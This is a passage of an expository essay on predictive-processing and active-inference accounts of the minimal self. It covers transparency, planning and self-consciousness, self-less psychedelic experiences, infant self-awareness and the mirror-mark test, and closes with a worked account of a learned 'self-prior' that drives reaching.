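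The account also covers "mineness", the feeling that an experience is one's own. Following earlier work by Hohwy, Limanowski and Blankenburg attribute it to successful prediction, which makes a sensation familiar by the time it arrives. This can't be the whole explanation, because people can predict the ticking of a clock much better than their own hiccups, but only the hiccups feel like theirs. Limanowski and Blankenburg could reply that the prediction has to come from the self-model, which would make its source matter more than its success.

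### Why the model doesn't seem like a model

People don't experience themselves as a hypothesis about the cause of their sensations. Limanowski and Blankenburg explain this with an idea from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that people experience being a self because their self-model is transparent. A mental state is transparent if a person experiences its content but not the process that produces it. When people look at a cup, for example, they seem to see the cup itself, not their brain's estimate of it. A state is opaque if the person can tell that their own mind or senses are producing it, as when someone notices that a ringing sound is in their ears and not in the room.

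On Metzinger's view, people don't experience their self-model as a model, just as they don't experience their model of the cup as one, but they take the content of the self-model to be themselves. Transparency also avoids an infinite regress, because a self-model that represented itself as a model would need a model of that model, and so on. Metzinger infers that if someone's self-model became fully opaque, their experience of being a self would disappear. Limanowski and Blankenburg suggest that a loss of transparency might occur in depersonalization, in which people feel detached from themselves.

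Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *'Seeing the Dark'*, connect opacity with expected precision. Accounts differ on where in the hierarchy opacity occurs. Limanowski and Blankenburg treat the highest level as completely transparent, whereas Friston has argued that high-level beliefs about possible futures are opaque, because people can regard them as mere possibilities and revise them in thought. Limanowski and Friston (2020), in *Attenuating oneself*, suggest a way to reconcile these views. Paying attention is itself something the brain chooses to do, so attending to the belief that guides this choice would require another choice at a higher level. People can therefore examine their plans, but whatever does the examining remains transparent.

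A robot may have no access to how it computes its battery estimate and may not recognize the result as an estimate. Its self-model is then transparent, in the sense that the robot can't see the process that produces it. But transparency can't turn a self-model into an experience, so whether the robot experiences anything is a separate question.

### Looking ahead

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, proposes that self-consciousness comes from planning. He starts from the idea that everything that lasts is self-evidencing, including a drop of oil in water, which keeps a measurable size while a drop of ink disperses. Something else must therefore distinguish a virus from a vegan, to use Friston's examples. An action's effects come after it, so a creature that predicts them needs a model with temporal depth, or "thickness". The further ahead the model reaches, the more possible futures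 it includes.

Friston concludes that creatures that move are self-conscious if and only if they model the consequences of their actions. A vegan has such a model, unlike a virus. Evolution also reduces surprise, through natural selection, but it has no such model. It selects among organisms that exist now, whereas a person selects among several imagined futures within one brain.

People need to know more about themselves to make longer plans. To reach for a cup, someone needs to know the length of their arm, but to decide whether to enter a marathon in six months, they need to know whether they tend to give up. According to Hohwy, people infer such traits as hidden causes of their own behavior, much as they infer causes in the outside world. *The Game of Self* (2026), a review in a social psychology journal, extends active inference to personal identity.

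Albarracin and Sakthivadivel suggest that precision explains why some parts of an identity last longer than others. For example, someone might rate their patience at 8 out of 10 and then get evidence that it is 4. If their belief is 16 times as precise as the evidence, they should lower the rating only to about 7.8. These accounts are about reflective self-awareness, which the robot's battery estimate does not provide.

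### The argument step by step

Together, these ideas give a path from free energy to self-awareness:

1. A system that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states.
2. A physicist can therefore describe it as keeping its surprise low.
3. Some of these systems choose actions by comparing the futures they expect.
4. To compare those futures, they need a model of themselves.
5. A system that uses such a model is aware of itself.

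Getting from step 1 to step 2 relies on the mathematics of the free energy principle, including its assumptions about blankets and noise. Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Friston argues that a system could not exist if it chose actions that failed to minimize surprise, so a system that models the future must choose actions that minimize expected surprise. At most, this shows how a system that plans must choose its actions to survive. An oak tree can live for centuries without planning, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given system plans.

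Step 4 is more convincing. Hohwy makes the same point, that a system can't predict what it would observe after an action without some model of the thing that acts. But this model may contain very little. A chess program compares millions of possible futures, and it only needs to represent one fact about itself, which color it is playing.

Step 5 has the least support. Friston finds it plausible to call planning systems conscious because they have "beliefs about what it is like to act". This phrase could mean that the system predicts what will happen if it acts, which is true of the robot. It could also mean that the system knows how acting feels, but this assumes the consciousness the argument is supposed to explain. Hohwy accepts that a creature could, in principle, do all of this self-evidencing without being conscious. In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (2020), Friston, Wiese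 and Hobson also call it speculative that further constraints on generative models might separate conscious from unconscious systems.

### Four test cases

| System | Fits the description in step 2 | Compares futures | Represents itself | Aware of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | Yes | No | No | No reason to think so |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | Barely, if at all | No reason to think so |
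| Person in dreamless sleep | Yes | Probably not | Yes, but mostly not in use | No |
| Planning robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

A thermostat could learn how quickly its heater warms the house and plan the night's heating so that the house is warm at seven. If it can turn the heating on or off for each of 16 half-hours, it has 2^16 = 65,536 schedules to choose from. It plans eight hours ahead and represents the effects of its own actions, but few people would call it self-conscious. So neither the length of a plan nor the number of alternatives seems to be enough for self-consciousness. Friston's restriction to creatures that move excludes the thermostat, though it isn't clear why movement should make the difference. Rorot's (2021) review, *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, concludes that the precision and complexity of the model appear to be the minimal requirements for conscious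 experience.

Describing a system as having a model is different from the system containing one, and the bacterium *E. coli* shows why the difference matters. Friston notes that rules linking each current situation to the best action can describe its behavior without attributing beliefs about the future to it. He says the same of pigeons, so if this description were enough to rule out planning, pigeons would not be self-conscious either. An animal may have a model of the future even when an observer can describe its behavior without one, just as a magnet may have no beliefs even when an observer can describe it as having them.

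An animal's behavior is better evidence of consciousness in situations where a simple rule would fail. George Deane's *Consciousness in active inference* compares hungry nematode worms, which search at random, with hungry ants, bees and rodents, which head for places where they have found food before. The nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, cancels some of the sensations caused by its own movements, but only to stop them from triggering reflexes. Deane concludes that it is unlikely to be conscious.

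According to Friston, people lose consciousness when their models become as thin as a virus's. But a person in dreamless sleep still has the knowledge they plan with, since they can use it again as soon as they wake. So Friston's condition for consciousness must be using a deep model, not just having one. Dreams are harder to reconcile with this condition, because dreamers have vivid experiences but often plan badly, and in most dreams they don't realize that they are in bed.

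The planning robot passes steps 1 to 4, so the argument implies that it is self-conscious. Friston also suggests that the system must be able to distinguish itself from others. This requirement wouldn't exclude the robot for long, because Lanillos and colleagues' robot could already tell its own arm from another robot's with a fairly simple calculation. Either robots like these are self-conscious or the argument needs another condition.

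### A model that includes its own existence

In *A beautiful loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) propose a candidate for the missing condition. In their theory, a conscious system has a unified model of its world, and possible inferences compete to enter it. The winners fit together and reduce uncertainty in the long run. For instance, someone who hears a bang and smells exhaust might experience a car backfiring instead of two unrelated events. The system then feeds the resulting model back through all of its levels, so that the model comes to include the fact that it exists. Laukkonen et al. call this epistemic depth.

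Laukkonen and colleagues regard a unified world model as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient without this feedback. They also distinguish epistemic depth from self-consciousness. Friston, by contrast, said in 2018 that consciousness requires self-consciousness.

The theory gives a reason to deny that the planning robot is conscious, but a programmer might remove that reason by sending the robot's combined estimate of the world back to every part of its software. It is hard to believe that this change alone would make the robot aware, so Laukkonen and colleagues would need to specify what kind of feedback counts. *Awareness of being*, a recent computational model of mindfulness, suggests that epistemic depth might arise when a system attends to the settings that control its own mode of thinking, for example whether it is focusing or letting its mind wander. The paper describes this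 connection as speculative.

### Consciousness without a self

Some people who have taken the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT report vivid experiences without a sense of self, which should be impossible if consciousness requires one. Deane quotes one person as saying, "I wasn't me any longer. There was no me." Another describes having been only a perceiver of sensations. Such reports are too common and too similar to dismiss, but they are hard to interpret because people write them from memory, and remembering an experience as one's own seems to put a self back into it.

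Limanowski and Friston consider two explanations. One is self-flattening, in which the brain's model loses temporal depth. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because it should reduce consciousness in general, as anesthesia does, and leave people with poor memories of what happened. The other is self-attenuation, in which the brain gives too little precision to evidence about itself.

As an invented example of self-attenuation, suppose the sensations from an action normally provide 4 nats of evidence that "I am doing this", which raises even odds to about 55 to 1. If the brain reduces the precision of these sensations to a tenth, they provide only 0.4 nats, and the odds fall to about 1.5 to 1. The brain could still use its self-model to direct attention, even though the person no longer clearly experienced being someone. Limanowski and Friston conclude that, in rare cases, the computational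 self-model can be present without the experienced self.

Even rare cases are a problem for step 5, since they would show that a system can use a self-model without experiencing a self. Limanowski and Friston could revise the claim to say that experiencing a self requires a self-model with enough precision. But their reason for thinking that the computational self-model remains in these cases is mostly theoretical. They argue that a conscious person must be controlling something, if only their attention. A better test would be to ask experienced meditators to switch their attention on cue while they report having no self. If they could do so normally, that would be evidence that they still have a working self-model even when they don't experience a self.

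Deane instead proposes that psychedelics weaken the brain's high-level beliefs, so prediction errors that would usually stay at lower levels spread upward. In this account, people can no longer predict the results of their own actions and thoughts, and the brain stops treating itself as their cause. Deane calls this a failure of sensory attenuation, which is almost the opposite of Limanowski and Friston's proposal that the brain attenuates evidence about itself too much. Both could be right about different signals, but because the framework can explain the same experience by either too much attenuation or too little, researchers need to measure attenuation independently. The force-matching task could do this. If Deane is right, people on a moderate dose should press more lightly than usual when they match a force with their own finger.

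To defend the link between consciousness and the self, Deane argues that the most basic part of experience is an evaluation of how well one's actions are going, felt as pleasure or distress. This evaluation survives the loss of the ordinary self, since people describe that loss as blissful or terrifying. However, one person Deane quotes said that sensory input was "not translated into needs, feelings, or acting". If that description is accurate, some experiences without a self may lack even this evaluation. Deane's defense also makes the claim much weaker, because most people mean far more by a self than an evaluation of how things are going.

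### Is the minimal self something the brain represents?

Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study the structure of experience from the first-person point of view, make the more basic objection that a self-model leaves out the subject of experience. For Zahavi and others, the minimal self is this subject, present in every experience, and not one of the things a person is aware of. A self-model could explain how people recognize their own bodies, but recognition can go wrong in a way that awareness of being the subject of an experience apparently cannot. Someone watching a security monitor might see a person with an open bag and take a moment to realize that they are looking at themselves. People in the rubber hand illusion are likewise wrong about which hand is theirs, but not about who feels the brush.

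The objection adds that explaining self-awareness as having a representation of oneself leads to a regress, because one would have to recognize that the representation was of oneself, which would already require self-awareness. *Selfing without a self*, which draws on active inference, Buddhist writing and advanced meditation, makes a related criticism. It argues that active inference accounts focus on the self that controls an organism and overlook the self that people identify with, which consists of elements of experience that create a subject without being perceived.

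Metzinger's idea of transparency answers part of this. A brain could represent the self without the person experiencing it as an object, just as people see a cup without noticing how they see it. The regress is also less of a problem if the brain doesn't have to recognize its self-model. The planning robot never works out whose battery its estimate is about. The estimate is about the robot's own battery because the robot's battery sensor updates the estimate and its wheels respond to it. This explains how a representation can be about the system that uses it, but it applies equally to a robot with no experience.

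Limanowski and Blankenburg also give a reply that concedes more to the phenomenologists. They describe the minimal self as an ongoing process of prediction, not a static representation, and they locate mineness in the flow of predictions through the whole hierarchy. Hohwy similarly suggests that the bare sense of existing doesn't represent any cause of sensations, but might reflect how well self-evidencing is going. If so, the phenomenologists would be right that the minimal self isn't a represented object, but it could still have a computational explanation. This reply faces the same difficulty as Seth and Tsakiris's account, because the brain predicts much that people never feel.

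## How self-awareness develops in infants and what the mirror-mark test measures

Infants can't describe their experience, as adults can after temporarily losing their sense of self, so researchers infer what infants are aware of from where they look, what they reach for and how their hearts and brains respond. This work is useful for theories of the self-model because everyone has to acquire one, and the order in which its parts appear is a clue to how that happens.

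### Movement and touch before birth

Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica (2024) report in *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in utero* that human embryos begin to move at 7 weeks and 2 days of gestation, bending the head or rump slightly to one side. They move their limbs by 8 weeks, and later in pregnancy they touch themselves. Craighero (2024) argues that these movements are random at first, and that repetition links each movement to the sensations it causes.

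Woźniak (2024), in *How to grow a self*, argues that links between motor activity and sensation are enough for a first self-model. In this account, a fetus starts with a model in which every sensation is noise. It then discovers that its own motor activity predicts some sensations and not others, and the predictable ones become the category "self".

As an invented example, suppose a fetus moves a hand toward its face 20 times and feels a touch there on 18 of them. In 20 similar periods without the movement, it feels only 2 touches. The total surprise under each model is:

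```
noise only (touch probability always 0.5):
    −40 ln 0.5                ≈ 27.7 nats

movement matters (0.9 with it, 0.1 without):
    −(36 ln 0.9 + 4 ln 0.1)   ≈ 13.0 nats
```

The second model has two touch probabilities instead of one, and a standard penalty for the extra parameter is half the logarithm of the number of observations, or 1.8 nats. Even after this penalty, the second model scores clearly better than the first. *Self-evidencing babies* (Friston, 2017) also describes the origin of the minimal self as a choice between models of this kind.

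Woźniak doubts that the fetus would be aware of what the categories mean, and leaves open whether it learns or inherits them. The best evidence that fetuses have these categories is that twins in the womb touch themselves, each other and the wall of the uterus in different ways. But a twin moves, and a fetus's own face is always within reach of its hand, so the differences in touch could come from the targets rather than the categories.

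In Woźniak's account, the fetus treats its mother as part of its surroundings. Ciaunica, Constant and colleagues (2021) object that predictive accounts overlook that every human first develops inside another human body. They describe pregnancy as co-embodiment and co-homeostasis, in which two bodies regulate themselves together. Ciaunica, Levin and colleagues (2024), in *Nested selves*, describe this using Markov blankets that the two organisms share, and emphasize the role of the immune system. *The fetus/infant* (2026) represents mother and child as two coupled generative models.

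These proposals are hard to test because everyone has spent time in the womb, so there is no comparison group. Infants born early are the closest approximation.

### A stranger's finger or one's own hand

In the rooting reflex, newborns turn their head and open their mouth when something touches the skin around it. Philippe Rochat, a developmental psychologist, found that full-term infants less than 18 hours old rooted more when an experimenter touched their cheek than when their own hand did. Many researchers take this as evidence that people can distinguish themselves from others at birth.

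Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, made this comparison in 27 infants who, on average, were born about nine weeks early and tested at 29 days old. In one session, a pediatrician touched the corner of the infant's mouth with a fingertip. In the other, the pediatrician guided the infant's own hand to the same place and slid it along the cheek. The infants opened their mouths or stuck out their tongues 35.7% of the time with their own hand and 24.9% of the time with the pediatrician's finger.

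This result is the opposite of what Rochat found in newborns and what Touraton and colleagues predicted. They still interpret it as early self-awareness, noting that Rochat's four-week-olds also responded more to their own hands. A difference in either direction would show that infants can distinguish the two touches if the touches were otherwise alike. But one was a tapping fingertip and the other a sliding hand, and an adult moved both.

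The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears. The reported p-value of 0.005 matches a one-sided test, but the result contradicts the prediction, so a two-sided test is more appropriate and would give about 0.009. The researchers had planned to test 19 infants and added more after seeing a result close to the significance threshold, which makes a false positive more likely.

### Connecting touch with sight

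*Mentalizing homeostasis* (Fotopoulou and Tsakiris, 2017) reviews evidence that infants also detect matches between the senses. Newborns prefer to look at a face being touched in time with their own, a procedure similar to that of the rubber hand illusion. At 3 to 5 months, infants respond differently to live images of their own moving body than to delayed or spatially mismatched ones.

Infants learn what they look like early in life. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of visual self-recognition in infancy*, found that 3-month-olds could tell their own face from another infant's and looked longer at the other infant. Most of them saw themselves in a mirror every day. But infants could prefer a new face to a familiar one without knowing that the familiar face is their own, since they could show the same preference if it were a sibling's.

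The ability to locate a touch in the space around the body develops later. Adults mislocate touches more often when their hands or feet are crossed, because the touched skin is no longer in its usual place. Begum Ali, Spence and Bremner found that crossing the feet also misled 6-month-olds, but not 4-month-olds. The younger infants did better apparently because they located touches only on the skin, with no conflicting location in space. This is hard to reconcile with newborns' sensitivity to matching touches on a face, unless noticing that two events coincide is much easier than locating them.

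Predictions about touch also change in the first year. PsyPost's *Babies as young as four months old show intriguing signs of self-awareness* describes an experiment in which infants felt a touch after seeing an object move toward or away from them. Older infants' brains responded more to the touch when the object had been moving away. The researchers interpret this as a prediction error, because an object that moves away shouldn't touch you. Predictive coding would lead us to expect this response, but so would any theory in which infants learn what usually precedes a touch.

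Infants use this knowledge when they reach for something on their own body. Chinn, Noonan and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Infant Reaching Strategies to Tactile Targets on the Face*, studied how infants refine these reaches during the first year. *Self Recognition and Tactile Guidance*, a UT Austin summary of the group's research, reports that practice with gentle touches speeds up this improvement and that infants who locate touches better are more likely to recognize themselves in a mirror.

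### Regulation by a caregiver

Unlike the runner in the blood sugar example, who could eat a snack before setting out, infants can't feed themselves or move somewhere warmer. They can't use action to test most of their predictions about the inside of the body, so they depend on a caregiver to do it for them. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris build their account of the minimal self on this dependence. When a hungry infant cries, someone brings milk, and the infant gradually learns a model of hunger in which other people's actions are among the causes of relief.

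Fotopoulou and Tsakiris conclude that even the most basic feelings of being a body have social origins. They claim that caregivers shape the quality of the minimal self's experiences, not that infants need a caregiver to have a minimal self at all.

In one study, infants under six months stopped crying and their heart rates slowed when their mothers carried them while walking, but not when their mothers held them while sitting. One type of nerve fiber responds to slow, caress-like strokes of 1 to 10 cm per second. These strokes slowed the heart rates of 9-month-olds, and in three studies with adults, they produced a stronger rubber hand illusion than faster strokes.

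This evidence shows that other people can regulate an infant's body, and that pleasant touch can affect ownership in adults. It doesn't show that regulation builds the infant's self-model, and Fotopoulou and Tsakiris say they know of no systematic developmental studies of whether affective touch does so. A 2026 review, *Development of interoception*, still describes a mother's affectionate touch as only a potential mechanism. Kollakowski (2025), in *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self‐Related Multisensory*, found a link between how mothers interact with their infants and how the infants' brains process self-related signals. The mothers' behavior might cause this, but mothers may also be responding to differences their infants already have.

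Woźniak gives interoception a smaller role because interoceptive signals change slowly and don't follow an infant's actions closely enough to separate self from other. Hunger, for example, could become part of the self-model only after the infant had learned this distinction through movement and touch. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris think the caregiver's body helps the infant learn it. The infant may treat the two bodies as one when the caregiver's actions match the infant's sensations, and learns from mismatches that they are separate.

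Mismatches are common, and *The body comes first* questions the assumption of constant synchrony between mother and infant. But if both matches and mismatches help build the self-model, it is hard to say which pattern of care would be evidence against the account. The account would be easier to test if it specified, for instance, how much mismatch would delay an infant's ability to distinguish synchronous from asynchronous stroking.

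### Rochat's levels

In 2003, Rochat arranged the development of self-awareness into a sequence that many researchers still use.

| Level | Approximate age | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Confusion | None, if newborns start at level 1 | No distinction between self and surroundings |
| 1. Differentiation | Birth | Different responses to one's own touch and another person's |
| 2. Situation | 2 months | Exploring how one's movements affect what one sees and feels |
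| 3. Identification | 18 to 24 months | Touching a mark seen in a mirror |
| 4. Permanence | 3 years | Recognizing oneself in photographs and old videos |
| 5. Self-consciousness | 4 to 5 years | Thinking about how one appears to others |

The general order is plausible, but most of the levels are open to dispute. The evidence for level 1 comes largely from the rooting experiment, whose result was reversed in preterm infants. The signs of level 5 also seem to begin early, since many children look embarrassed in front of a mirror by the age of two. Levels 2 and 3 are more than a year apart, and infants learn to reach for places on their own bodies during that gap. If they pass the mirror test because of that skill, level 3 may be less of a new kind of self-awareness than its name suggests.

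### How the mirror-mark test works

The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror-mark test in 1970. He let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, put a red mark on their faces while they were under anesthesia, and watched whether they touched the mark when they saw their reflection. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror didn't touch it. *Just Before I Recognize Myself* describes a version for children that Beulah Amsterdam published in 1972. The mother put rouge on the side of the child's nose, and the child looked in a mirror. Amsterdam tested 88 children between 3 and 24 months old, and 65% of those aged 20 months or more recognized themselves.

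More recent versions of the test add controls. In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, which followed children from 9 months to 4 years, each child first had to look into a large mirror at least three times without a mark, to show how often children touch their faces anyway. Then, out of view of the mirror, a parent marked the child's face while appearing only to wipe it, using a cloth that had lipstick on it. None of the children touched their face in response to the wiping.

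Tests with animals need stricter controls because researchers can't ask an animal who is in the mirror. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* (2008) tested birds with either a bright mark or a black one that was almost invisible on their black throats, and with either a mirror or a non-reflective plate of the same size. A bird that felt the mark would scratch at both colors, and a restless bird would scratch with or without the mirror. Only a bird that used its reflection should scratch more when it had both a bright mark and a mirror.

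Researchers also differ in what they count as a pass. *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* passes any child who touches the mark, says their own name or uses a word such as "me". A toddler who says "me" but doesn't touch the mark would pass under this rule but fail under one that requires touching it. This makes pass rates from different laboratories hard to compare.

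### What a pass shows

Gallup and others interpret mirror self-recognition as the beginning of self-awareness. On more conservative interpretations, a child who passes the mirror-mark test has learned something useful about mirrors and faces. Woźniak favors the conservative view and explains the change as the child acquiring a new model.

Infants between 6 and 12 months tend to treat their reflection as a playmate. By then they have a model of how their body looks from their own viewpoint and a model of how other people look and behave. Neither model fits a child in the mirror who copies their every movement perfectly. Prediction errors build up until the infant combines the two models into a third, of how their own body looks from outside. Woźniak compares this to a flash of insight.

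The new model seems to be limited at first. Woźniak notes that children who pass the mark test with a mirror need several more months to pass it with live video, and recognize themselves in photographs or delayed video only at around four. Some cases of brain damage also suggest that the brain represents the two views of the body separately. For example, a 52-year-old man with a degenerative disease could point to parts of his own body on request only while looking in a mirror.

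A failure is even more ambiguous than a pass. To touch the mark, children have to notice it, connect it with their own face, know where to reach and want to touch or remove it. *What is special about our own face?* lists variation between cultures among the main criticisms of the test, citing research by Tanya Broesch, Rochat and colleagues. They tested 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and 6 years old, and almost none touched the mark. Six-year-olds who can talk about themselves are unlikely to lack self-awareness. The children may not have known whether they were allowed to remove something an adult had put there, or may not have thought it worth removing.

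The same ambiguity affects the results from animals. *Mirror stimulation in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* lists great apes, dolphins, elephants, horses, some members of the crow family and the cleaner wrasse, a small fish, among the animals whose behavior fits a pass. *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* describes mixed results among gorillas, some of which have attacked their reflections. The test may measure a mixture of abilities and motives that varies between species. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the test measures reflective self-awareness, which would mean that a fish may have it while many gorillas don't.

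Researchers can directly test some explanations for why an animal fails the mirror-mark test, such as a lack of interest in the mark. *Wild recognition* (2025) used laser spots to mark 112 wild baboons, and also marked 91 of them on a part of the body they could see without a mirror. The baboons often reached for these directly visible spots, but they didn't appear to recognize themselves when a spot was visible only in the mirror, so a lack of interest can't fully explain the failure.

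Rhesus monkeys also usually fail the mirror-mark test. However, *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* reports that monkeys with surgical implants on their heads used mirrors to groom around the implants. An implant may matter more to a monkey than a spot of dye. Other rhesus monkeys have learned to pass after weeks of training with a laser they could see in a mirror and feel on their skin. Woźniak takes this as a sign that self-recognition depends on general learning and not on an ability that only apes evolved.

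Positive results need controls too. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)* (2026) reports that a whale named Natasha used a mirror to examine herself. In one session, she did the same in front of the control surface used in place of the mirror. The researchers suggest that the light made this surface reflective that day. That explanation is plausible, but a reflective control weakens the comparison.

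### Training infants to reach for their own faces

If infants need to know where to reach to pass the mirror-mark test, practice at reaching should help them. Lisa Chinn, Jeffrey Lockman and two colleagues tested this in *Tactile localization promotes infant self-recognition in the mirror-mark test* (2024). UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes the procedure. When children were about 14 months old, the researchers began placing small vibrating discs on their foreheads and cheeks, and the children reached up to touch them. They then turned the children toward a mirror and watched them reach for the discs again. After that, the children took the standard test, with a spot of paint or makeup on their faces. They passed if they touched the mark while looking in the mirror, or if they said their name or a word such as "me".

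The researchers repeated the test every month until each child passed or reached 21 months. A control group made the same kind of visits and saw the mirrors but never had the discs. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Touch and See*, also mentions a second control group, matched by age to the trained children. The trained children recognized themselves earlier than both control groups. Since the first control group also had repeated visits and time with a mirror, these can't explain the difference.

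UT Austin reports that the children who touched their faces more passed the mirror-mark test about two months earlier, on average, than children typically do. The difference between the trained children and the controls could be larger or smaller.

Chinn and Lockman's team conclude that infants come to recognize themselves in a mirror through perception and action. In their view, touching their own bodies teaches infants how to reach for places on them, including those they can see only in a mirror. Woźniak's account instead involves a flash of insight about who is in the mirror, which should depend less on practice at finding a touch on the cheek. The two could still work together, because a child who knows exactly where their cheek is would get a clearer prediction error when the hand of an apparent stranger in the mirror always arrives at the same place and time as the child's own.

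The training can't fully separate these explanations because it combined touch with mirrors. *Self-recognition* (2024), a commentary in the same journal, stresses that the infants touched the disc while seeing themselves. They may have become better at reaching for their faces, or learned that a spot on the face in the mirror goes with something on their own skin. The rhesus monkeys' laser training taught a similar association. The infants may also have learned only a game of touching their face when they saw something on the reflection's face.

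Training some infants with the discs but without a mirror would help decide between these explanations. If they also passed early, practice at locating touches would be enough. It would also help to know whether trained children said "me" or their own name earlier, because the training didn't rehearse those responses.

The study is good evidence that experience can speed up self-recognition, but weaker evidence against the view that brain maturation controls when it appears. Children might need both a sufficiently mature brain and the right experience, and a two-month gain is compatible with maturation setting the earliest possible age.

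### Two weeks with a toy mirror

Time with a mirror may also affect much younger infants. Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026), in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, gave 4-month-olds a cloth book for two weeks. Each book had a 14 by 10 cm mirror, but a flap covered the mirror in half of them. Parents aimed for about 20 minutes of play a day. According to their daily reports, infants with the uncovered mirror looked at their reflection for an average of 18.4 minutes a day, and the others for 6.6 minutes.

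Before and after the two weeks, the infants watched videos of other infants moving their mouths or eyebrows. The researchers recorded activity in the infants' own facial muscles to see whether they copied the movements. They also measured a brain rhythm that weakens when the sensorimotor cortex is active. Among the 52 infants with usable brain recordings, those with the mirror showed more activity over the right side of the cortex's face area after training (p = 0.002). Among the 76 infants with usable muscle recordings, the mirror made no significant difference to how much they copied the faces.

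The brain result needs replication. Of the 52 infants, 34 had too little usable data from before the training, so the researchers filled in the average for each infant's group. The p-value of 0.002 comes from an unplanned analysis that used only the recordings from after the training. In the planned analysis, the interaction that would show a greater change in the mirror group just missed significance (p = 0.052).

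Richmond and colleagues designed the study to explain how infants come to copy other people's expressions, and they didn't test self-recognition. But seeing their face move while feeling it move could also help infants connect a mark in the mirror with a place on their own face. Researchers could test this by giving the same infants the mark test in their second year and checking whether those who had the mirror pass at a younger age.

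## The self-prior: a learned density of familiar sensations that drives reaching

Infants reach for a vibrating disc on their cheek or a sticker on their arm, and they get better at it with practice, but practice doesn't explain why they reach at all. A sticker does them no harm, and taking it off brings no food or warmth. An active inference model of this behavior needs a preferred prior that makes a stickered arm undesirable. In the first section's sticker example, a designer set this prior by giving touch a probability of 0.05.

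Kim and colleagues propose that an agent can learn this preference for itself. Their model, which appeared in April 2025 and was later revised, contains a probability distribution over the agent's own sensations, which they call the self-prior. It gives a high probability to combinations of sensations that the agent has often had, and a low one to combinations that it has rarely or never had. The agent uses the self-prior as a preferred prior, so it acts to bring about what it usually feels.

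### Fixed and learned preferences

Kim and colleagues divide each observation into two parts. The extrinsic part, oE, contains sensations that the agent must keep within limits to survive, such as its blood sugar level. The intrinsic part, oI, contains sensations that can vary without danger, such as the pattern of touch on an arm. A designer fixes the preferred prior for oE, and the agent learns the one for oI, which is the self-prior. If the two parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the expected free energy has four terms:

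```
p̃(o) = p̃(oE) × p̃(oI)

G ≈ − E[ ln p̃(oE) ]                 fixed preferences
    − E[ ln p̃(oI) ]                 self-prior
    − E[ KL[ q(s | o) ‖ q(s) ] ]     expected information gain
    − E[ H[ q(a | s) ] ]             variety of actions
```

As before, a lower G is better, and expected information gain lowers it. The first term is now low if the agent expects to meet its survival needs, and the second is low if it expects familiar sensations. H in the last term is entropy, which is larger when the agent spreads its choices over more actions. The terms for fixed preferences and the self-prior differ only in where their distributions come from.

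Kim and colleagues say that expected free energy balances different motives automatically because it measures all of them in nats. But the balance depends on how sharply peaked each distribution is. With the blood sugar preference from the runner example, a shortfall of 1 mmol per liter adds 2 nats to expected free energy. Replacing a sensation the agent has had one time in a thousand with one it has had a fifth of the time lowers expected free energy by 5.3 nats. This agent would deal with an odd feeling on its arm before its falling blood sugar. Kim and colleagues left the fixed preferences out of their experiments to isolate the effect of the self-prior, so the experiments don't test how the two motives combine.

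### A hand with five positions

In the simpler of the two experiments, the agent's right hand can be in one of five positions along a line, numbered 0 to 4. Its left arm lies under positions 1, 2 and 3 and has a touch sensor at each. The three sensors can be on or off independently, which gives 2^3 = 8 touch patterns and 5 × 8 = 40 possible observations. At each step, the agent can keep its hand still or move it one position left or right. It chooses among all 3^4 = 81 sequences of four actions by comparing their expected free energy.

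A sensor is on if the hand is above it or a sticker is attached there. If the hand is above the sticker, the agent feels only one touch, so this feels the same as a hand on the bare arm.

Kim and colleagues gave the agent accurate knowledge of how its actions move the hand and which touches result. The agent therefore had to learn only the self-prior, which it did by recording how often it had each observation. All 40 observations started with the same probability. At this stage, the agent didn't respond to a sticker, because every sequence of actions had the same expected free energy and it chose among them at random.

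The agent then moved its hand at random, which researchers call motor babbling, for 10,000 steps with no sticker on its arm. It felt a touch whenever its hand was above the arm and no touch when the hand was at position 0 or 4. If the hand spent about equal time in each position, five observations would each have a probability of about 0.2, and the other 35 would have almost none.

After this learning phase, a simulated caregiver attached a sticker at position 1 while the hand was at position 4. The agent moved its hand to position 1. When the caregiver moved the sticker to position 3, the hand followed.

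### Why the agent reaches

To see how the self-prior produces this movement, suppose that one action could take the hand straight from position 4 to the sticker at position 1. The probabilities here are illustrative:

```
                         probability    surprise
touch at 1, hand at 1    0.2            −ln 0.2   ≈ 1.6 nats
touch at 1, hand at 4    0.001          −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 nats
```

The agent knows exactly what it will feel after each action, so it has no information to gain, and its expected free energy G is the surprise under the self-prior. It weights each action in proportion to e^(−G), which here equals the probability of the resulting observation under the self-prior. The odds therefore favor reaching by 0.2 / 0.001, or 200 to 1.

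The agent reaches because putting its hand on the sticker restores the usual match between where it feels a touch and where its hand is. Once the hand is there, the agent has little reason to move it away, since the unfamiliar sensation would return. This calculation gives the agent no interest in the sticker itself and no goal of removing it.

To detect the mismatch, the self-prior has to learn touch and hand position jointly. If the agent learned only how often it feels each pattern of touch, a single touch at position 1 would have a probability of 0.2 wherever the hand was. Learning the two separately and multiplying their probabilities wouldn't help, because both observations would get 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Kim and colleagues compare the self-prior to a body schema because it combines touch with posture and guides action. The comparison fits Head and Holmes's patient who could locate a touch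 but not the touched hand, and so couldn't combine touch with posture.

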